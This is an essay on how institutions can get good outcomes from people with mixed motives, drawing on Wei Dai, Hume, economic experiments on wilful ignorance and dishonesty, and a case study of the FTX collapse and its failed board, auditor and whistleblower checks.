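# Getting good outcomes from people who are not reliably motivated to do good: legibility, outside checks and binding commitments

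## The problem of doing good through people who partly want to look good

Most projects that aim to benefit the world depend on people with mixed motives. Founders, officials, doctors and donors may want to do good but also want admiration, money or office, and sometimes they want those things more. Political philosophers and economists have long asked which rules and institutions produce good results even with such people. David Hume gave the best-known answer in 1741, when he advised anyone designing a government to assume the worst about everyone in it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, raised the question again in January 2023. He asked how anyone can reliably do good through people who are not reliably interested in doing good, which covers charities and social movements as well as governments. He added that he didn't see many people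 trying to solve this, or even talking about it.

Dai asked this question during an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the effective altruism movement, had collapsed two months earlier, and many members felt tainted. A member who posts as technicalities wrote *On being compromised* (2023) partly to console them. It argued that nearly everyone who acts in the world ends up with something to be ashamed of, and it listed admired people and institutions that had done harm, such as the European Union, whose farm policy hurts poor farmers abroad, and Mother Teresa, whose hospices rarely gave pain relief. Another member, Habryka, replied that four of the five examples had predictably done more harm than good overall. Others thought this far too harsh, and the disagreement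 was never settled. Dai wanted to know why good intentions go wrong so often.

He suspected that good intentions are partly a front, and that people are altruistic mainly when they have an audience. He said such a person strongly wants to do things that look good, but has little motive to search a plan for hidden flaws, which show only later or only to people whose opinion the planner does not care about. We can call this person an unreliable altruist, someone who does good when others can see it or when it requires little sacrifice, but not dependably when it is hidden or requires a lot.

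### Three tests of altruism

The post's author, who signs replies as Gavin, thought this too bleak, because nearly everyone has something they would call good intentions and most people never exploit anyone on a significant scale, so the link between good intentions and disaster can't be very strong. Gavin preferred an explanation from moral licensing, the idea that people have a real sense of duty but exhaust it long before their appetite for gain. Against the stronger view that all altruism is disguised selfishness, Gavin offered three people: Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who pressed his colleagues to wash their hands; Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto; and Sophie Scholl, whom the Nazis executed for distributing leaflets against them. Someone defending that view can always invent a hidden preference strange enough to explain such cases, but it is hard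 to see how that improves on the plain reading that these people cared about something besides their own welfare.

Dai immediately gave up pure egoism. He reasoned that if everybody were selfish, nobody would believe a show of goodness, so some altruism must be real for faking it to be worthwhile. He did remove Semmelweis from the list, because a doctor with good evidence that hand-washing saves lives could reasonably expect to persuade the profession and gain great status. On that view, Semmelweis made a sensible selfish gamble that went badly. Sendler and Scholl seemed to Dai, at least at first glance, to be real altruists.

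He still thought that people who choose altruistically when it requires a real sacrifice may be "few and far between", and he named three choices that would identify them. They try hard to find flaws in their own supposedly altruistic plans, give up power after taking it for a supposedly temporary purpose, and forgo hidden bets. Hidden bets are gambles that on average benefit the person who takes them but harm the world, with a downside that others cannot see.

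These tests are hard partly because people get little praise for passing them. A founder who spends a month looking for the reason their charity will fail, and finds it, ends up with a smaller charity. An official who hands back emergency powers on the agreed day has only done what everyone expected. A person who turns down a hidden bet can't easily take credit for it, because others didn't know the bet was there. Experimenters have measured how ordinary people behave when nobody can tell what they did.

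An older model of Dai's suggests that asking people about their motives would be a poor substitute. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), he imagined a mind with an unconscious master that wants health, sex, status and power, and a conscious slave that chooses the actions. The master steers the slave with pleasure and pain and by changing what it cares about. Such a mind can seek power for reasons it sincerely believes are altruistic, then lose the altruism once its power is secure, without ever having lied. Dai offered this as a toy model, and by 2023 he thought it perhaps too bleak as a picture of real people. Even without accepting the model, one can take from it the warning that sincerity before gaining power is weak evidence of what someone will do afterwards.

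### Why people play down risks

Dai returned to the subject in 2024 with an explanation that requires only an ordinary desire for status, not deliberate scheming. People give status to those who try to do good before anyone knows how the attempt will turn out. They more or less have to, because consequences can take decades to appear and a would-be benefactor needs encouragement and influence now to get the project done at all. But this timing changes what someone who wants status aims at. Admitting a serious risk of harm means admitting that the project does less good on average than it seems to, which lowers their status just when others are granting it, while any harm would come later. So they play down the risk to others, and perhaps to themselves.

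The reputational half of this has some experimental support. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people hold back from warning about unlikely but large-scale dangers because they expect to be blamed for alarmism and for wasting society's resources if the danger never arrives. The reluctance was stronger when a person would be the only one warning, and when the risk was speculative. It appeared among local policymakers and legal experts, and in both American and Chinese samples. However, the participants were judging warnings about dangers to society, not about their own projects. It seems likely from these results that people are even less forthcoming when the warning would count against themselves, but the studies did not test this.

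Dai suggested that individuals keep asking themselves and others which risks they might be overlooking, dismissing or playing down. He tried this publicly on his own work, which is mostly writing about neglected ideas. He listed several risks, including that readers might take an idea too far, that an idea might turn out to be more useful for harm than for good, and that he might delay progress by publishing an idea first and then not pursuing it as vigorously as someone else would have. He offered no mitigation for the last risk beyond thinking about it.

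Organisations can also create posts dedicated to managing risk, either within one organisation or with authority across a whole community. Everyone who gives others status can give more to people who take risks seriously and less to those who don't.

Dai thought this social remedy was tricky because insiders know more than outsiders, so an organisation can satisfy outsiders with a display of caution. He called this "risk management theatre", after security theatre, which makes people feel safe without making them safer. His fallback was to look for failures too obvious to disguise, such as keeping no written list of the organisation's main risks or deflecting questions about them. Even this proved awkward. He drafted an example of someone deflecting such a question, then deleted it because the person was probably trying to improve things from inside and he did not want to spoil the relationship.

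Readers of the 2024 post had similar stories. One had found that people who invite public criticism of their plans mostly regret it, because so few others do it that a well-examined plan ends up looking unusually dangerous. Another, who had worked on recruiting people to the movement, said that colleagues with doubts left and were replaced by more optimistic ones. This reader also said there was plenty of money for recruitment but none for finding out whether it did any good. If that account is right, a group can end up with nobody looking for hidden flaws just because the doubters leave, even if no member is especially vain.

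### A hidden bet in numbers

Suppose the head of an admired project can take a gamble with even odds. If it succeeds, the taker gains 10, in whatever mix of money and status they care about, and the world gains 5. If it fails, the taker loses nothing, because outsiders put the failure down to bad luck or never hear of it, and the world loses 20. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

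- for the taker, ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = +5
- for the world, ½ × 5 + ½ × (−20) = −7.5

A purely self-interested person takes the bet. If others impose a penalty F on the taker with probability p whenever the bet fails, the taker's expected value becomes ½ × 10 − ½ × pF, which is negative only when pF exceeds 10. If outsiders catch every failure, a penalty just above 10 deters the taker. If they catch one failure in ten, the penalty has to exceed 100, so no penalty will deter a person who has only 50 to lose.

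Deterrence is harder still when failure is unlikely. Suppose the gains are the same, but the bet succeeds nine times in ten and the world loses 60 when it fails. The bet is still bad for the world, with an expected value of −1.5, but pF must now exceed 90 to deter it, because success is nine times as likely as failure. Small probabilities of great harm are difficult to deter by punishing people afterward, and people in the *Crying wolf* studies were also reluctant to mention this kind of risk beforehand.

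Even partial altruism reduces the penalty needed to deter the bet. Suppose the taker values each unit of the world's gain or loss at *a* units of their own, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The condition for deterrence becomes pF > 10 − 15*a*. Anyone with *a* above two-thirds refuses the bet without any penalty, while someone with *a* = 0.1 takes it unless pF exceeds 8.5. So a check only has to supply the deterrence that altruism doesn't, provided that the check does not itself lower *a*, which critics of fines and surveillance say it can.

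Punishing all failures alike also deters honest risks along with bad ones. If the world stood to lose 2 instead of 20, the bet would be worth taking, with an expected value of +1.5 for the world, but the same penalty would still stop it. Somebody therefore has to judge the bet itself and not just its result, preferably before anyone places it.

Whether anybody can do so depends on legibility, which is how well an outsider can see and understand a plan, an action or a problem in order to judge it. A founder who publishes the odds and the possible losses in advance makes the bet legible. But legibility alone doesn't stop anyone. An outside check is a review by someone who does not answer to the person under review and whose findings have consequences. Even a thorough report is not an outside check if the founder hires, pays and can dismiss the auditor who writes it.

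Precommitment works earlier, by removing or penalising one's own later options now so that a plan survives a change of motive. A founder who still means well might give the power of dismissal to people the founder cannot replace, because the founder doubts what sort of person will be in charge in five years. All of this assumes that outsiders could recognise the danger if they looked. Dai also worries about what he calls illegible problems. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him in 2026, describes these as crucially important issues that almost nobody has noticed. For these problems, p is close to zero whatever the penalty.

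### Designing for knaves

Hume held that people designing institutions should not count on any altruism. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, he adopted a maxim from earlier political writers that in fixing the checks of a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest. Without such checks, he thought, citizens have only the goodwill of their rulers to rely on, which is no security at all. Alexander Hamilton quoted this knave principle, and the National Constitution Center's introduction to Hume's *Essays Moral, Political and Literary* ranks Hume fourth among the secular authors whom Americans cited most between 1760 and 1800.

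Hume considered the maxim that everyone is a knave true in politics but "false in fact". He found this strange, and explained it by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains individuals, who are mostly honest in private dealings. But a party member can count on the party's approval for anything that serves it, and soon learns to despise opponents' complaints. Majority voting makes this worse, because once self-interest sways the majority, the whole assembly acts as if nobody in it cared about the public.

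Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, put this in modern terms. Someone who openly cheats a trading partner bears the whole loss of reputation, but a cheat in a group of n people bears only about 1/n of it because the disgrace is shared. In the hidden bet, joining a group therefore divides the reputational part of F by n. The same is true of joining a movement whose members admire one another's good intentions.

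The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended the knave principle on other grounds. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985), starts with the example of a person who pays a builder a large sum in advance. That person will have chosen a builder with a good reputation, but the lawyer still drafts the contract as though the builder were a rogue, because the contract exists to cover that possibility.

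That shows which case a check is for, but not how heavily to weigh the bad case against the good things that a tight rule prevents. Their argument about the weighting is arithmetical. They compare monopolists who restrict output to maximise profit with public-spirited ones who do not restrict it at all, and in their model the loss to society rises with the square of the restriction. If half the monopolists hold back 10 units and half hold back none, the losses are proportional to 100 and 0, which average 50. A designer who assumes that a typical monopolist holds back 5 units will predict a loss of 25, half the true figure. To get the right total from a single type, the designer has to assume a monopolist who holds back about 7 units and is therefore greedier than average.

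The hidden bet gives a similar result. If half of the people who come across it have *a* = 1 and half have *a* = 0, the average is 0.5, and the formula sets pF just above 2.5. A penalty of that size stops nobody, because the altruists would refuse the bet even without it and the others still take the bet.

This is a good argument, but it holds only if harm grows more than proportionally as conduct gets worse. It recommends designing for someone worse than average, which is weaker than Hume's assumption that everyone is a knave. Brennan and Buchanan accept that strict rules also block good acts. A constitutional duty to balance the budget, for example, would sometimes constrain far-sighted politicians as well as spendthrifts.

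They give further reasons for pessimism, which may matter more for Dai's problem. The person who intends to exploit a monopoly most fully will be among the highest bidders for it, and positions of power likewise tend to attract the people who value power most. So the average official may well be worse than the average citizen. Mild altruism also fails easily when people don't expect others to cooperate. In one of their numerical games, a player who values another person's dollar at ten cents cooperates only if they expect nine in ten of the others to cooperate too.

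Farrant and Paganelli agree that designing institutions for angels and getting knaves is much worse than the reverse, which wastes some effort and perhaps some efficiency. But they question who would write the rules. Buchanan fills public offices with self-interested people and then restrains them with a constitution, which on their reading only angels would draw up and enforce. They think Hume avoids this problem because the restraint he describes comes from self-interest and didn't need an angel to plan it. In his account, the House of Commons could seize the whole constitution but doesn't, because the Crown has offices to give away and individual members would rather have those.

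The contrast is slightly overstated. Hume wrote that the Crown prevails when "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his balance of knaves relies partly on the votes of people who are not knaves. Unreliable altruists are also easier to work with here than Hume's knaves would be. They do good when it requires little sacrifice and others can see it, and both are often true when they write a strict rule for their own future conduct. The same person can help draft a good constitution and need to be restrained by it a few years later.

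### What this means for the long-term future

The question matters more the further ahead one looks. In a 2013 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways the far future might turn out well. People who want good lives for themselves might bargain with each other and build a world that is good to live in, or some people with altruistic values might use their influence to create one. Which account someone believes affects what they will want to work on today: well-run governments and markets for the first, or more influence for altruists for the second.

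Christiano suspected that altruists would account for most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources, in part because self-interest gives people little reason to create large numbers of happy new lives. He also doubted that competition must eliminate altruism, because competition favours patience in the long run, and people can be patient on behalf of others.

Dai's unreliable altruists hold influence because others trusted their good intentions, so they are more than self-interested bargainers. But it isn't safe to let them use that influence unchecked.

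In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what happens when most, some or none of the people with power aim at what is good overall. They assume that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value, and compare humanity to a ship bound for a small and distant island. If nobody on board cares about the island, arriving there would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something else explained it, such as wages. A crew who care only about their pay will reach the island if they get paid only for doing their jobs.

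Humanity became vastly richer even though very few people were trying to make the whole world wealthy. This is an encouraging precedent, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it carries over. Self-interest is enough to sustain trade because both sides gain. But self-interested people have no comparable reason to create good lives that don't benefit them, or to avoid creating bad lives that do.

They place more hope in a world where a minority aims at the good and bargains with everyone else, because people who care about different things can often all get most of what they want. Threats, concentrated power, or voting that rewards displays of group loyalty could ruin this. They also don't expect greater wealth to solve the problem by making altruism cheap. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year,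 or some 6% of that income. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5% to 10% of what it could be.

The crew's wages are the part of the analogy closest to Dai's question. They give the crew a reason to reach the island only if someone who is not on the payroll knows where it is, checks that the ship has reached it, and holds the money until then. If the crew report their own arrival, they can be paid without getting there.

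## Experiments on what people do when nobody can tell

Dai suspected that many people are altruistic mainly when they have an audience. Experimenters can test this with small sums of money, because they control what participants know and who can find out what each participant did. Their standard tool is the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides money with a stranger who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would keep it all. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* (Yamamoto and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that dictators give away about 28% on average and that one in six gives half.

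This apparent altruism depends partly on who knows about it. In earlier experiments that Yamamoto and Hashimoto review, dictators gave less the more anonymous they were. They also gave less when they could take their money and leave without the recipient ever hearing about the game. By contrast, in one older experiment, people who had imagined a lonely girl's feelings spent more time with her whether or not others could see them, but a follow-up failed to reproduce that result.

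### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked what dictators do when they can avoid finding out whether they are hurting anyone. The dictator chooses between option A, which pays them $6, and option B, which pays them $5. In the plain version, the other person gets $1 under A and $5 under B, so a dictator can give up $1 to make a stranger $4 better off. Of the dictators who saw all these amounts, 74% chose B.

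In the hidden version, dictators saw only their own payments. They knew that the other person's payments could follow either of two patterns, with equal probability:

- conflicting interests: the other person gets $1 under A and $5 under B
- shared interests: the other person gets $5 under A and $1 under B

Dictators could reveal the answer for free by clicking a button, but 44% never did. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators chose the fair option, half the share in the plain version.

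It is hard to explain this by saying that some people are generous and others aren't. Suppose, as in the hidden bet, that a dictator values each dollar the stranger gets at *a* dollars of their own. In the plain version, B gives up $1 to gain the stranger $4, so they choose it if *a* is above one-quarter. The same person should also click the button in the hidden version, because clicking is free and lets them give up $1 only when that gains the stranger $4. If they take the $6 without looking, the stranger gets $3 on average. If they looked first, they could make sure the stranger gets $5, at an average cost of 50 cents. So if *a* were a fixed trait, the two versions would give about the same result. Instead, *a* seems to fall for roughly a third of these participants when they have the chance not to look.

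Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. To divide the blame, they also had two dictators each choose between the same payments, with a third person ending up with $1 only if both chose selfishly. Each dictator was then much more likely to choose selfishly, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper. This fits Hume's view that honour restrains people less when they act in groups.

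Some dictators may have stayed ignorant only because clicking the button took effort. In a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) replaced the button with two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. They also handled the payments in envelopes, so that not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. The gap was, if anything, larger, with 78% choosing fairly when the consequences were plain and 22% when they could stay ignorant. Only 27 of the 54 students were dictators, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, when the consequences were plain, most dictators gave up a dollar even though nobody else could find out, presumably to help the stranger or to keep a good opinion of themselves.

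The effect also appears in much larger samples, though it is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they received it automatically. *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?* (Reynolds, 2023) notes that people who asked for the information were 6.9% more altruistic than people who were given it. This would be expected if more altruistic people are more likely to ask.

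### How many people switch

Most of these experiments compare one group with another, so they can't show how many individuals change their behaviour. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) followed 878 people who made two decisions affecting a charity over about ten days, one with the consequences plain and one where they could stay ignorant of them. Of these people, 61% chose generously both times, 19% chose selfishly both times, and 17% were generous only when the consequences were plain. About 3% were generous only when they could stay ignorant, so some of the 17% were probably just inconsistent. Less generous participants were also more likely to drop out, so the 61% may be too high.

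| Experiment | Chose fairly when consequences were plain | Chose fairly when they could stay ignorant | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Yamamoto and Hashimoto (200 Japanese adults) | 70% | 55% | 61% |
| tho Pesch and colleagues | 77% | 65% | 23% |

Some people stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. When participants in the 2026 study divided money between two charities, with nothing to gain themselves, 20% still didn't look, compared with 23% when their own money was at stake. Some may dislike difficult trade-offs, and others may not pay attention. By the researchers' count, only about 21% of those who stayed ignorant with their own money at stake behaved as if they wanted an excuse. The charity loses either way, but a penalty might deter someone who wants an excuse, while an inattentive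 person needs someone to show them the information.

How the choice is presented strongly affects how many people stay ignorant. In one experiment, the share fell from 42% to 25% when participants had to answer yes or no to seeing the other person's payment. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compiles 14 studies in which the share ranged from 16% to 73%. Some experiments, including one in Norway, found no effect. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* also found none among bribe-takers. It points out that taking the largest possible bribe may not break a strong norm in some settings, which would leave people with little to excuse.

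Loyalty to a group doesn't seem to help. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* (Robbett, Walsh and Matthews, 2024) reports an experiment with American partisans in which the chance to stay ignorant raised selfish choices by about 21 percentage points when people faced an opponent and about 32 when they faced someone from their own party.

Grossman and Hua also cite evidence that ignorance can protect people from blame. An outside check that punishes only those who knew about a flaw therefore gives everyone else a reason not to look for one. A safer check would hold people responsible for failing to look and make them say explicitly whether they looked.

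### Lying about a die

Other experiments let people lie with no risk that anyone can prove it. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combines 565 experiments covering 44,050 choices. In a common design, participants roll a die in private, report the number, and receive $1 for each point. Experimenters can't tell whether any particular person lied, but they can compare the reports with what fair dice produce. Honest reports would average 3.5, but the estimated average is about 4.24.

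Researchers estimate the share of liars from the lowest number, because nobody gains by falsely reporting a one. About 17% of participants should roll a one, so if only 8% report it, about half of those who rolled it must have lied. This method gives an estimate of 52% liars in the die experiments, and a similar calculation gives 30% in experiments with a coin. About half of people also lied about how many puzzles they had solved, and about half lied when they could profit by misleading another participant.

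Many liars stopped well short of the maximum. In the puzzle experiments, participants claimed to have solved only about 17% of the puzzles they had failed. People also lied less in experiments where the researchers could trace an individual's true result.

These percentages are less reliable than the sample size suggests. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, examined some of the experiments behind them. One experiment counted as 100% dishonest, but that figure covered only people who had chosen a game that made sense only for cheats. Another result came from 12 Franciscan nuns, none of whom lied for gain. A single paper that offered people a chocolate for the right coin flip entered the average 48 times. Gerlach and colleagues corrected some errors, which left the estimates at 50% for dice and 30% for coins, and accepted that the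 averages reflect whatever experiments researchers happened to run. The safer conclusion is therefore that many people lie a little, and that many others stay honest although nobody could catch them. It would be a mistake to conclude that half of humanity lies when it is safe to.

### Lost wallets and moral licensing

The best evidence for a more optimistic view comes from outside the laboratory. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet around the corner, asked an employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent and held a grocery list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency.

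Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Reporting rates there rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Members of the public, however, predicted that the American rate would fall from 73% to 55% as the sum rose, and 279 academic economists predicted a slight fall.

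Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the result, since neither security cameras nor witnesses meaningfully changed it. In a sample of returned wallets that the researchers collected, more than 98% of the money was still there, so employees weren't generally returning the wallets and keeping the cash. Including a key, which is useful only to the owner, raised reporting by 9.2 percentage points, so some employees probably cared about the owner. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

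As Scientific American points out, the study doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find on the street. Rates also ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and part of that variation may be because the study counted only emails. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023, they got a similar email rate but recovered more wallets than the original study would suggest. FORRT's replication database entry, *Civic honesty around the globe*, lists the outcome as mixed.

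Many employees were honest, while many dictators avoided a free click that would have revealed the covered payment. One plausible reason is that the employees couldn't avoid knowing who would suffer, because the wallet contained a name, a key and a shopping list. If so, being able to avoid knowing who gets hurt does more damage than being unobserved. The comparison is loose, because the two settings differ in many other ways. But it is worrying for Dai's problem, because a hidden flaw is usually more like the covered payment than the wallet. The people it will harm may be far away or not yet born, and nobody tells the founder who they are.

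Gavin's explanation for why good intentions go wrong is moral licensing, the idea that doing a good deed makes people behave worse afterwards. This has weaker support. Several large replications have found a smaller effect than the original experiments suggested, or none. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, concluded that journals' preference for positive results had probably exaggerated the effect. So there is little reason to think that a benefactor's past good deeds make their next decision worse.

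### When an audience makes people worse

Players in dictator games behave better when others can identify them, but being identifiable may make people less willing to share bad news. In the studies by Caviola and colleagues, fear of blame discouraged people from warning of natural, technological and financial risks. The fear is reasonable, since someone who correctly warns of a 1% chance of disaster will look wrong 99 times out of 100.

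Making people's conduct more visible helps only if the people watching approve of the right action. Many hidden flaws will probably do no harm, and only one or two people know about them. If those people's colleagues dislike bad news, more visibility could mean that fewer flaws get reported. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts issue warnings anonymously. That would remove the fear of blame, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a particular warner has been right before.

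### From a few dollars to great power

These experiments support a milder version of Dai's premise. Most people will give up a little when they can see that it helps someone, often even in private. A sizeable minority stop giving when they can avoid knowing the consequences, and others are selfish either way. These people matter more in an institution than in a laboratory. A board of five picked at random from the participants in the 2026 study would have only about an 8% chance of including only people who had been generous both times.

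It is much harder to say how people behave when more is at stake. The wallet study found that people were more honest when the sums were larger, but *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which 10,923 participants could cheat together, found that people cheated more when the financial incentives were high. Neither covered stakes as large as a fortune or control of a government, and their participants hadn't spent years competing for power.

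The head of an organisation can often also decide whether anyone collects the information at all, which participants in these experiments couldn't do. A dictator in the laboratory could decline to press the button that revealed the information, but it already existed and the experimenter had made it free.

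## FTX: a declared altruist with no effective outside check

Sam Bankman-Fried had far more at stake than anyone in those experiments, and he could also control what other people found out. He went into finance to earn money to give away, and by 2022 he was one of the largest donors to effective altruism. He ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX promised to keep its customers' deposits safe, but Alameda spent billions of dollars of that money, and both companies went bankrupt in November 2022.

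Alameda made a series of bets with customers' deposits without the customers' knowledge. If the bets did well, Bankman-Fried could keep or donate the profits, and the customers would get back only what they had deposited. If the bets did badly, the customers would bear the loss.

### How the deposits reached Alameda

Judge Barrington Parker (2026) summarised the trial evidence in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, when a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. FTX co-founder Gary Wang, who testified for the prosecution, said that some customers who thought they were sending money to FTX were sending it to Alameda's bank account. FTX still credited them with the deposit, so they saw nothing unusual.

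Alameda could also take money through FTX's software. Traders on an exchange can borrow against collateral, and if it loses too much value, the software normally liquidates them, selling their holdings before they owe more than they can repay. Alameda was exempt from liquidation. Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote special privileges into the code, which let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts and gave it a $65 billion line of credit.

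Part of this had an innocent explanation. Alameda was FTX's main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other people can trade. An exchange has good reason to give such a firm credit, so someone who discovered the exemption could easily take it for a technical convenience. FTX's chief lawyer, Can Sun, learned of it in August or September 2022. But according to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), which a former prosecutor wrote for the bankruptcy court, Sun testified that he didn't know until 7 November that it let Alameda withdraw customers' money.

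When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, Alameda's net worth fell from more than $40 billion to around $10 billion, and lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX couldn't pay them all, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

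### Repaying the customers

Most customers have since received more dollars than FTX owed them on the day it failed. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payment of about $900 million to creditors for 31 July. By then, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), customers with approved claims were due a total of 105% of their claims. However, the court valued those claims at the prices of 11 November 2022, when a bitcoin was worth just under $17,000. A customer who had owned one bitcoin would therefore get less than $18,000, although the price later passed $100,000.

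Bankman-Fried argues that the recovery supports his defence. He testified that he thought Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, so it could repay everyone. Some of his investments did very well. The newsletter writer Molly White notes that a stake in the AI company Anthropic substantially helped repay customers.

The appeals court held that none of this mattered legally. As Parker explains, FTX defrauded its customers as soon as it transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly Bankman-Fried believed he would return it, so the court didn't need to decide whether his investments were sound. The repayments don't show that they were, because one good result is weak evidence of the odds beforehand, and the customers who carried the risk had no share in the profits from Anthropic.

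Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon in June 2026, the same week he lost his appeal. In September he asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, and the government's reply was due on 16 November.

### What the board, auditors and investors could see

FTX barely had a functioning board. John Ray, who took over as chief executive and had earlier managed the liquidation of Enron, told the bankruptcy court that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Even an attentive director would have had few records to check. In a report described by Fortune (2023), the new management complained of a "pervasive lack of records" and said the executives didn't even have a full list of employees. Bankman-Fried testified that his biggest mistake was not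 having a risk management team.

Two firms audited the main exchanges, and both correctly identified customers' money as an area of risk. The auditor of FTX.US, the American exchange, decided that the figure for money owed to customers, over $200 million, had a high risk of being wrong, but completed only one of the four tests it had planned. The auditor of FTX Trading, the international exchange, listed the separation of customers' assets as a significant fraud risk, but didn't investigate unusual transactions that would have exposed the problem. To verify Alameda's $1.2 billion debt to FTX, it only asked Bankman-Fried to confirm the debt.

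Cleary took these findings from lawyers for the bankrupt companies, who had some reason to find fault because they thought the companies might have claims against both auditors. But even if the lawyers were too harsh, the arrangement was poor, because auditors who depend on their clients for payment have a well-documented tendency to report what the clients want. FTX.US wanted audited accounts to get a licence, and FTX Trading wanted them for a possible stock market listing, so each was buying a document that others required. The American auditor eventually drafted letters describing weak internal controls, and FTX.US then dismissed it. The timing doesn't prove that the letters were the reason, but nothing prevented FTX.US from dismissing an auditor for writing them.

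Investors had more power, because they could refuse to invest until they got answers. But a venture fund expects many investments to fail and hopes a few will make enormous profits, so it has less reason than a depositor to worry about a small chance of ruin. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture capital firms, put in over $200 million and later wrote it all off. Investors were also competing for shares in a fast-growing company, and some of what they saw was false. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that Bankman-Fried had him backdate and falsify revenue figures.

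### Regulators and staff

FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas. American regulators supervised only parts of the group, and FTX worked to keep it that way. According to Cleary, FTX.US looked into getting certain American licences, found that the available options might expose Alameda's trading to regulators, and lobbied to change the rules instead.

Japanese regulators required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from the company's own. FTX's Japanese subsidiary let customers start withdrawing their money in February 2023, about two years before customers of the main exchange received their first payments. The comparison is imperfect because FTX had bought the Japanese business only in 2022 and had less time to misuse its deposits. Still, the rule seems to have protected customers without anyone having to judge whether Bankman-Fried was a good person.

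Some of the staff did speak up. Lawyers for the bankrupt companies found that FTX had agreed to pay more than $25 million to seven whistleblowers, and concluded that its own lawyers had not properly investigated the complaints:

- A lawyer at Alameda objected that it was handling customers' funds without the necessary licence. FTX's lawyer Daniel Friedberg fired the complainant, who had worked there for less than three months and received $2 million.
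- An executive at FTX.US wrote to Bankman-Fried that the group was misleading regulators and investors. Friedberg suggested an apology. The executive resigned and agreed to a settlement worth more than $16 million.
- Another whistleblower alleged that FTX was mixing customers' money with its own, which was the central fraud. FTX paid an outside law firm about $21,000 for work that included drafting a separation agreement, and didn't ask it to investigate.

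FTX also hired the law firm that had represented one of the whistleblowers, at $200,000 a month for five years. In the six months before the bankruptcy, the firm produced one three-page memorandum, which a non-lawyer wrote. These payments lowered *p*, the chance of detection in the earlier formula for deterring a hidden bet. They cost only about 0.3% of what the customers lost.

The few people who knew the most had become part of the fraud. Singh testified that he wanted to resign because of the enormous scale of the wrongdoing, but he also signed blank cheques that helped hide the source of political donations. Ellison said that working under Bankman-Fried had made her more willing to lie and steal. Hume feared something similar from groups, whose members care mainly about one another's approval.

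### The charities and the warnings of 2018

The charities knew least about FTX's finances. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in effective altruism, pointed to Cleary's finding that the FTX group had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. A charity with a modest grant had no right to inspect an exchange in the Bahamas. It also had good reason not to ask, since asking awkward questions would most likely have lost it the grant.

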